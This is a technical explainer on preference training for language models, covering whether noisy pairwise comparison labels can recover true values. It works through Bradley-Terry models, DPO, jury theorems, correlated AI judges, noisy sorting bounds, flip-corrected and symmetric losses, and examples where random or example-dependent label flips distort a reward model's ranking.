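# Is Getting the Sign Right Enough to Learn Values from Noisy Comparisons?

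## Comparisons, rewards and the argument that direction is enough

Preference training is a stage in the development of AI language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It comes after developers have trained the model to predict text from a very large collection, which gives it broad knowledge and fluent language. The model can still give unhelpful or unsafe responses, so developers collect judgements of its responses and adjust it to make the better ones more likely. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt (the user's question or request) and picks the better one. The resulting comparison label records which response is better (the direction) but not how much better (the magnitude).

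Many comparison labels are wrong, and how much this matters depends on what training needs from them. If it needs only the direction, meaning which response is better, a large set of labels could be useful even if a quarter of them were wrong, because the correct majority would outweigh the rest. But if training also needs the magnitude, meaning how much better that response is, or if the errors favour the same kinds of response instead of cancelling out, the model could develop a consistent bias towards responses its developers would call bad.

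### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better, instead of writing a formula for good behaviour. The contractors took three to five seconds to answer, and the agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the game or simulator. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the agents learned just as much from them.

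Developers of language models adopted this design and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train the model further on good responses that people have written, which produces the reference policy. A policy is the model's probability of giving each possible response to each prompt.

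In one pair from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the label records a preference for the second answer. Liu and his co-authors note that comparing two such answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The drawback listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, is that comparisons may hide how strongly the judge felt. Developers have mostly accepted this. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), earlier researchers avoided asking how strong a preference was because they feared noisy, badly calibrated answers and extra mental effort. Whitfill and Slocum themselves asked labellers how much they would pay for the better response.

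The judge can also be another AI model. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges agreed with human preferences about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time.

From the labels, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how judges choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

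$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred by the judge to", $P$ is the probability of that preference, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$, in which $e$ is the constant 2.718..., turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the labels they collected as probable as possible under this formula. Adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences in scores.

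The last step is to train the policy to earn high scores. Developers rarely let it chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which gives the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

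The policy in training is $\pi$ and the reference policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the outer one over prompts $x$ from a collection $\rho$ and the inner one over the responses $y$ that the policy gives to a prompt. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

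$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, includes a run of this kind. Its developers used an openly available reward model to score every response the policy produced. They took the prompts from an existing preference dataset but did not train the policy on its labels.

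In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the equation for $\pi^*$ to express the score as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that cancels whenever two responses share a prompt, then substituted this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparison labels. In theory, they reach the same best policy as with a reward model, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

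### One prompt, three responses

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with true values of 0, 1 and 3. A response's true value is how good it is by the standard the developers have in mind, and nobody observes this value directly. The order from worst to best is A, B, C. The magnitudes also show that the step from B to C is twice the step from A to B.

If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with these values, they pick B over A 73% of the time, C over B 88% of the time and C over A 95% of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives each response with probability one third, so its average true value is 1.33. With a perfect reward model and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A about 4% of the time, B 11% and C 84%, and the average rises to 2.65.

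A sign can be right or wrong at three places in this process.

A judge compares B and C and picks B. The Bradley-Terry model assigns this label a probability of 12%.

Suppose response C is better than response B, but a reward model gives B a score of 1.4 and C a score of 1.1. The learned difference, C minus B, is then negative when it should be positive. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) multiplies the learned difference by the true difference and counts the sign as right if the product is positive. A wrong label doesn't always cause a sign error, because other labels can outweigh it. The error can also occur when the labels are correct, because the reward model has to score responses that nobody compared, using features they share with responses that somebody did.

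**The update to the model.** A training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The step goes the right way on B and C if it makes C more probable relative to B. All responses depend on the same parameters, so a step based on a different pair of responses to a different prompt can also change the probability of C relative to B, including in the wrong direction.

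### Four premises

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) defend the view that direction is enough in *GOPO*. They argue that a reward model fitted to comparisons may get the signs of score differences right, but that the sizes are often biased. They therefore discarded the sizes and trained policies on the rank of each response among several to the same prompt. On summarisation and chat, an AI judge preferred these models, at most points in training, to models trained on the sizes as well.

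Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Labels are right more often than wrong, so with enough of them the errors cancel and training recovers the true order.
2. The true order fixes which policy is best.
3. Updates that follow correct signs move the model towards that policy.
4. The signs stay right on the outputs that the policy comes to produce.

If all four hold, a developer doesn't need to measure how much better one response is than another, or to find and fix each wrong label. There are decent reasons to believe each of the four.

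Labellers disagree a lot but do much better than chance, which is the starting point for expecting their errors to cancel. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the pipeline to language models, labellers who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. If two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate, that level of agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. The majority of three labels matched the researchers' own choice in 77% of cases, against 72% for a single label. The project usually collected only one label per pair, so most of the pooling had to come from training the reward model on many different pairs. Even when labellers were unsure of their labels, including those labels worked better than leaving them out.

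Newer figures are similar or somewhat lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. Such inconsistency doesn't contradict the premise. Sun and his co-authors assume that a label is right at least half the time, and more often as the true gap widens, so mistakes are most common when the two responses are nearly as good as each other. In the example, judges mix up A and B far more often than A and C. Christiano and his co-authors also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap.

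If the aim is to pick the single best response, it seems obvious that the order of the responses settles which policy is best. C is at the top whether it is worth 3 or 300. Sun and colleagues accordingly hold that a reward model needs to match the true values only up to a monotonic transformation, which is any rescaling that preserves their order. They call this property order consistency. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem for KL-regularised training, which spreads probability over many responses. If a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the policy that maximises the objective has a higher average true value than the reference policy. The proof requires only that the responses are not all equally good and that the reference policy gives each of them some probability.

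The running example shows how much distortion this allows. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 2 and 2.1, which keeps their order but nearly erases the gap between B and C. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A 6% of the time, B 45% and C 49%. Its average true value is 1.93, well above the 1.33 it started from. The theorem guarantees this kind of improvement, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy.

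Training updates follow the sign by design. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. Many small steps, each in a good direction, ought to produce a good result. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports useful training from contrast alone. Training the model to imitate a certain set of responses no longer improved it, but running DPO on pairs of those responses and even worse ones did. The pairs were built on the principle that the gap between two responses matters more than the quality of either one.

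Suppose that training changes the policy so that it begins to give a fourth response, D, which no judge ever compared with A, B or C. The reward model will still score D, and the argument requires it to rank D correctly against each of the other three. One reason to expect this is the KL penalty. Rafailov et al. describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and the formula for $\pi^*$ shows how strong its effect can be. If the reference policy gives D a million times less often than C, then with $\beta = 1$ the score of D must exceed that of C by almost 14 points before the trained policy gives the two equally often.

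Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues did this with the agent's latest behaviour and found that it prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Companies do something similar on a larger scale. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they seldom run the pipeline just once and keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so a response like D can get its own labels in the next round.

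## Recovering an order from noisy comparisons

The argument that direction is enough starts from the claim that errors cancel when labels are right more often than wrong. The simplest test of the claim is a single pair of responses that many judges compare. Suppose each judge independently picks the better response with probability $p$, and the developers go with the majority of $n$ labels. If $p$ is above one half, a standard inequality limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

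$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

To bring this limit down to 5%, developers need about 150 labels at $p = 0.6$ and 38 at $p = 0.7$. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives roughly 65 and 15. Either way, the number of labels is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin over one half, so halving the margin quadruples it. At $p = 0.55$ the inequality gives about 600.

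When $p$ is below one half, adding labels makes the majority less accurate. At $p = 0.4$, a single label is right 40% of the time, but the majority of 150 labels is right at most 5% of the time. Developers who knew that $p$ was below one half could reverse every label, but they can't learn this from the labels alone. If 60% of judges pick B over C, then either B is better and $p$ is 0.6, or C is better and $p$ is 0.4.

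### Judges who make the same mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, his jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter is independently right with the same probability above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger (odd) group, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

Judges who never speak to each other can still fail to be independent, because shared evidence, concepts and methods can lead them to the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these shared influences common causes and notes that the correlations they produce are usually positive, meaning that if one judge is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

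Two recent measurements show how much this matters when the judges are language models. Both use the effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges on preference pairs, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

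In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 10,000 times.

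Better judges don't solve the problem by themselves. Hossain and his co-authors found that three leading models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs in one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled this effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a higher effective number doesn't always mean higher accuracy. The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly less often than the three leading models voting alone.

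### From one pair to a whole ranking

To rank $N$ responses, developers have to single out one of $N!$ possible orders, which takes about $N\log_2 N$ bits of information. A comparison without errors supplies at most one bit, so they need roughly $N\log_2 N$ comparisons. Errors reduce what each comparison supplies. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out the exact price for long lists when each label is wrong with probability $q$ and developers may repeat a comparison as often as they like:

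$$\left(\frac{1}{1-h(q)} + \frac{1}{(1-2q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}}\right) N\log_2 N$$

Here $h(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the information that errors destroy. The first term is the number of comparisons needed to find each item's rough place, and the second is the number needed to make sure that neighbours are in the right order. For 1,000 responses, the formula gives about 10,000 comparisons with no errors, 23,000 when 10% of labels are wrong, 65,000 at 25% and 430,000 at 40%.

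Repeating a comparison doesn't help if it gives the same answer every time. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) therefore studies the case where each pair gets only one label. It assumes that each label is right with probability at least $1/2+\gamma$, for some fixed margin $\gamma$, and that errors on different pairs are independent. Under these assumptions, we can't expect to recover the exact order of a long list, because a single noisy label may be the only evidence of which of two neighbours ranks higher.

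Developers can recover an order close to the true one. Braverman and Mossel took the order that contradicts the fewest labels and proved that, with high probability, the average item lands within a constant number of places of its true position, however long the list, and no item is off by more than a constant multiple of $\log N$. The majority bound applies here too. If a wrong order and the true order disagree on $d$ pairs, the wrong one can fit the labels as well as the true one only if at least half of those $d$ labels are wrong, and the probability of that is at most $e^{-2d\gamma^2}$. An order far from the true one disagrees with it on many pairs, so it is very unlikely to be the order that contradicts the fewest labels.

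*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can improve on these rates. It also gives a fast algorithm that achieves them when fewer than a quarter of labels are wrong.

Asking judges how much better the winner is can make it harder to recover an order, even though it provides extra information. In the simulations in *When Less Is More* (2025), a simple counting method recovered the true ranking more accurately from win-or-lose labels than from graded ones, and the advantage grew as the grades became noisier. This is decent support for using only the direction of each comparison when the order is all one wants.

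### What stochastic transitivity buys

Braverman and Mossel's fixed margin is unrealistic for near-ties, where judges do little better than chance. A more natural assumption is strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if X ranks above Y, judges pick X over any third item Z at least as often as they pick Y over Z. The earlier example satisfies this assumption, since judges pick C over A more often than they pick B over A.

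The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition, but so do many patterns of choice that no single score per item can reproduce. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and whose comfort declines in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise they choose on comfort, with some randomness. They pick car 1 over car 2 in 75% of cases and car 3 over car 4 in 63%. If each car had one score, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would therefore be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4, which would make the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But buyers pick car 1 over car 3 in 88% of cases and car 2 over car 4 every time, so no set of scores fits these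 percentages, even though the order of the cars is clear.

Dropping the assumption of a single score requires surprisingly little extra data. Shah and his co-authors studied how accurately all the preference probabilities can be estimated from one label per pair. With or without the single score, the best achievable mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, apart from logarithmic factors. The difficulty is computational, since they knew of no fast method that reaches this rate for every strongly transitive pattern.

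A much weaker assumption is that the better item of each pair wins more than half the time. Any method's worst-case error is almost as bad under this assumption as with none. So labels that are merely right more often than wrong can be used to recover an order, but they don't necessarily show how strong the preferences are.

### Preferences that run in a cycle

All of these results assume that a true order exists. Suppose instead that a third of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preference is cyclic even though each judge is consistent, and collecting more labels only confirms the cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives all three responses the same score, so KL-regularised training leaves the policy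 unchanged.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. It is less clear how often cycles occur. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also showed that, with at least three judges who rank at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Their theorem allows some responses to be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits, so cycles are probably less common than it suggests for prompts with plainly good and bad answers.

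A cycle also needn't involve the best response. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them. For cases with no overall winner, Liu and colleagues examine Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. (Whether the majority should decide at all is a separate question.)

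Ordinary mistakes can produce cycles in the labels even when a true order exists, so these cycles are weaker evidence against an order than cycles in the underlying preferences would be. If a true order exists and each label is independently right with probability $p$, the labels for three items form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. That is 19% at $p = 0.75$, compared with 25% for a judge who flips a coin.

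In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used the share of circular triples to check language models that ranked people for housing support and emergency care. Of the three models they tested, Llama had the fewest contradictions within a run, while Qwen produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Developers would want to check consistency both within and across runs. Pokharel and colleagues point out that neither check can detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

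### When most pairs get one label

Preference datasets are far sparser than this theory requires. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses have only $N/2$ labels. With 200,000 responses, there are 100,000 labels, but ranking all the responses would take at least 3.5 million.

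How well an order can be recovered depends on which pairs are compared, as well as on the number of comparisons. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the number of comparisons fixed but spread them over fewer pairs of models. With just enough pairs to link every model to the rest, the ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the full design. With modestly more pairs, the correlation rose above 0.8. Typical preference data are less connected than even the sparsest of these designs. If each response is treated as a separate item, most pairs have no link to any other pair, so responses to different prompts have no common opponent through which to compare them.

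Reward models can avoid this problem because responses share features. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each for a different prompt, the two responses differ only in that one contains a factual error. Judges label each pair once and prefer the accurate response in 700 of them. No pair has a second label to correct the first, but all 1,000 labels help estimate the same quantity, the penalty for a factual error. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate it at about 0.85 points, the natural logarithm of 700/300. If the labels are independent and each is right with probability 0.7, the chance of getting the sign wrong is negligible, because correct labels on some pairs outweigh mistaken labels on others.

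Sun and his co-authors proved a general version of this. With enough comparisons, a neural network fitted this way recovers the true differences in reward, although the guaranteed rate is slower when responses have more features. They also recommend comparing responses to different prompts because, under fairly mild assumptions, the gaps in quality are wider on average and judges make fewer mistakes.

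However, their proof assumes that the difference between a judge's errors on two responses follows the same distribution for every prompt and every pair, so errors cannot depend on what a response contains. Braverman and Mossel don't require full independence, but they do require each label to be right with probability above one half, whatever the other labels are. Neither condition holds if judges tend to be misled by the same kind of response.

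The *Jury Theorems* entry describes the same difficulty for voters. Making their errors independent requires holding the common causes fixed, which means looking at one type of case at a time. But some types are misleading, and in those the average voter is wrong more often than right.

For reward models, this means that labels have to be right more often than wrong within each group of pairs that the model can distinguish from other pairs, not just on average. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the worse response has a more confident tone. Overall, they are right 71.5% of the time. A reward model that can't detect tone might apply what it learned from the larger group to the smaller one and rank both correctly. A more capable model can detect the tone and learn to reward it, and more labels of the same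 kind would make this error more likely.

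## Learning when some labels are wrong

Whether correct labels outweigh wrong ones depends on how the wrong labels arise. Learning theory distinguishes constant, example-dependent and adversarial flips.

Under constant flips, every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, whatever the two responses contain. A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes errors of this kind. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues trace the idea to 1988 in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Constant flips can also describe some biases. A labeller who favours the response on the left might be wrong on 5% of pairs when the better response is on the left and on 35% when it is on the right. If developers show the responses in random order, a reward model that ignores position learns what it would from constant flips at 20%. Nishimori and colleagues derive this kind of equivalence from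 the fact that swapping two responses reverses the label.

Under example-dependent flips, $\varepsilon$ varies from pair to pair. It may be higher when the responses are long, when they are almost equally good, or when the worse one sounds more confident. Under adversarial flips, someone who wants to corrupt the training chooses which labels to reverse, and the theory assumes only that the number of reversed labels is limited.

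### Constant flips shrink a preference

Suppose that judges prefer C to B with probability $p$ before any flips. The recorded label favours C if the judge prefers C and no flip occurs, or if the judge prefers B and a flip does occur:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, then $\tilde p$ is on the same side of one half as $p$, so the order does not change.

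Wrong labels shrink the magnitude of the preference. With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the recorded probability is 0.74. In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference in scores equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Strong preferences shrink the most. At this flip rate the recorded probability can't exceed 0.8, so the log-odds can't exceed 1.39, however much better one response is. A true difference of 1 point becomes 0.57, while a difference of 4.6 points becomes 1.35.

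In the example with true values 0, 1 and 3, suppose judges compare every pair equally often and 20% of labels flip. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0, 0.47 and 1.35. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy has an average true value of 2.04, compared with 2.65 without flips. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.45 would recover almost all of the loss, because the flips shrink the two gaps between adjacent scores by similar proportions. With larger gaps between the true values, no single value of $\beta$ would undo the distortion.

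### A loss that corrects for flips

Developers who know the flip rate can also correct for it in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a Bradley-Terry model, the loss on one label is $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Natarajan and his co-authors replaced a loss of this kind with

$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

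If $z$ is the difference in the correct direction, training sees $z$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-z$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The average corrected loss is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-z) &= \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(z) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}\\ &= \ell(z)\end{aligned}$$

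because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. On average, the noisy labels now give the same loss as clean ones, so the correction recovers magnitudes as well as order.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied the same correction to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. They also examined an older remedy, conservative DPO, which averages the loss on the label with the loss on its reverse. This makes the shrinkage worse, and in the example above it would turn the recorded 0.74 into a target of 0.64.

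The correction becomes useless as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it multiplies $\ell(z)$ by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times $\ell(-z)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.49$, the multipliers are 25.5 and 24.5, so each label contributes two large terms that cancel only on average. Ray Chowdhury and his co-authors proved, for a simplified class of policies, that the error in the learned policy is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, with $d$ parameters and $n$ labels. To keep this bound the same as it would be without flips, developers need about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 100 times as many at 45% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At one half, the formula divides by zero and the labels contain no information.

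Large models create a second difficulty. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the corrected loss simplifies to $\ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}z$, which has no lower bound. A model that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering it by making $z$ larger on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. The cancellation works only if the model has to treat many similar pairs alike.

In the 2024 experiments, on film-review sentiment and on helpful and harmless dialogue, robust DPO outperformed ordinary DPO under heavy noise. Nishimori and colleagues later tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and gave it the true flip rate. With 40% of the dialogue labels reversed at random, an AI judge preferred robust DPO's responses to reference responses 79.7% of the time, and ordinary DPO's 79.6% of the time. Ordinary DPO had scored 84.5% with no added flips, so the reversals lowered its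 score by only about five points, which is good evidence that random errors cancel. Perhaps robust DPO's correction added nothing because it mainly restores magnitudes.

### How random flips can reverse an order

The shrinkage formula applies when the learner can fit each preference separately. Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a more restricted learner can get the order wrong when labels are flipped at a constant rate. Their learner uses boosting, which combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. It chooses the weights by minimising a convex loss, one whose slope never becomes less steep as an error grows.

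Their construction needs only four examples and two features. For preference training, we can read the features as accuracy and detail, and each example as the better response's features minus the worse one's. The last column shows the score differences a linear Bradley-Terry model learns when 20% of the labels flip.

| Number of pairs | Difference in accuracy | Difference in detail | Learned difference in score |
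|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Rewarding accuracy alone would rank all four pairs correctly. The model instead learns a weight of 1.64 for accuracy and 2.60 for detail, and gets two of the four wrong.

This happens because the labels omit magnitude. With 20% flips, the loss on any pair is lowest at a score difference of 1.39, the limit found above. The pair in the first row reaches that difference with an accuracy weight of about 1.4, and a much larger weight would greatly increase the loss on the flipped copies of its label. But a weight of 1.4 gives the other pairs a difference of only 0.07. Adding weight to detail lowers the loss on the pair in the last row much more than it raises the loss on each of the two middle pairs, so training keeps adding it until the score differences for those two have the wrong sign.

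Long and Servedio proved that for every flip rate between zero and one half, and every loss in a broad convex class that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, there is a dataset of this form on which the learner gets half the examples wrong. Without flips, the same kind of learner gets them all right. Stopping training early doesn't prevent the failure.

The result depends on the linear model. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) showed in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, trained with convex losses on the same data, learn the best possible predictions at any flip rate below one half. These classifiers can score each example separately, so a limit on one score doesn't affect the others. A large neural reward model is much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't imply that it will fail. But any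 model that generalises has to share some parameters between large differences and small ones, and the example shows how that sharing can turn a loss of magnitude into the wrong sign.

### Losses that ignore magnitude

The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 for a pair in the right order, avoids this failure. If a model's error rate on clean labels is $L$, its error rate on noisy labels is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)L$, so the model with the fewest errors on noisy labels also has the fewest on clean ones. But the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the scores to reduce it.

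Symmetric losses keep the useful property and are practical to train with. They satisfy $\ell(z)+\ell(-z) = K$ for some constant $K$, so when labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the average loss is $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell(z)+\varepsilon K$, and the same model is best with or without noise. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, which never exceeds 1 however confidently a model contradicts a flipped label, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing with the model's confidence.

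Nishimori and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. With 30% of labels reversed, the Bradley-Terry loss ranked 66% of test pairs correctly and the sigmoid loss ranked 81% correctly. On the Llama model, the sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 2.5 points on the dialogue data with 40% of labels reversed, and by 5 points on a second dataset.

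Nishimori and his co-authors point out that no symmetric loss can recover the size of a difference in reward, even from perfect labels. Robustness to noise also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed a simple dataset on which a classifier trained with the convex symmetric loss $1-z$ gets half the examples wrong, whether or not any labels are flipped.

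### How often people disagree

As with the summarisation labels, agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of the flip rate. If their errors are independent and equally common, agreement on a share $A$ of pairs implies $\varepsilon = \tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{2A-1}\big)$. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, which implies an error rate of about 11%. When people relabelled the verified pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) without AI tools, they matched the original labels 76% to 81% of the time. If errors flipped labels at a constant rate, rates like these would be manageable. At 11%, developers would need about 1.6 times as many labels as they would without errors.

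Other measurements cast doubt on a constant flip rate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) left out pairs on which labellers had reported only ties or slight preferences, and still found opposed preferences on about 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), the majority of experts and the majority of crowd workers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of MultiPref comparisons. Adding more crowd workers wouldn't remove that disagreement, because it is between groups. The disagreement also wasn't concentrated on close contests, since the rate on a broader measure of divergence was 48% when the two competing models were closely matched and 51% when they were far apart.

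In *Whose Gold?*, the disagreements between experts and crowd workers cancelled out enough that both groups ranked the dataset's six models in the same order. But ranking six models is a weak test, and a reward model learns from individual comparisons as well as from averages over a dataset.

Strong preferences aren't fully reliable either. In the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better. Removing a few careless labellers probably wouldn't fix the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's ratings varied between similar items, and found a continuous range from consistent to inconsistent people, with no separate group of bad labellers. (Some disagreement also reflects different values, in which case neither label need be an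 error.)

### When the flip rate depends on the example

If $\varepsilon$ varies from pair to pair but stays below one half, the shrinkage formula still preserves the direction of each preference. But it no longer guarantees the order of responses that judges rarely compare directly, because different preferences shrink by different amounts.

Suppose accuracy is worth 2.2 points and polish is worth 1 point. Errors of fact are hard to spot, so 35% of labels flip on pairs that differ in accuracy, but only 5% flip on pairs that differ in polish. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such pairs would assign 0.49 points to accuracy and 0.89 to polish. It would rank a polished, inaccurate response above a plain, accurate one, although labels on both kinds of pair are right more often than wrong.

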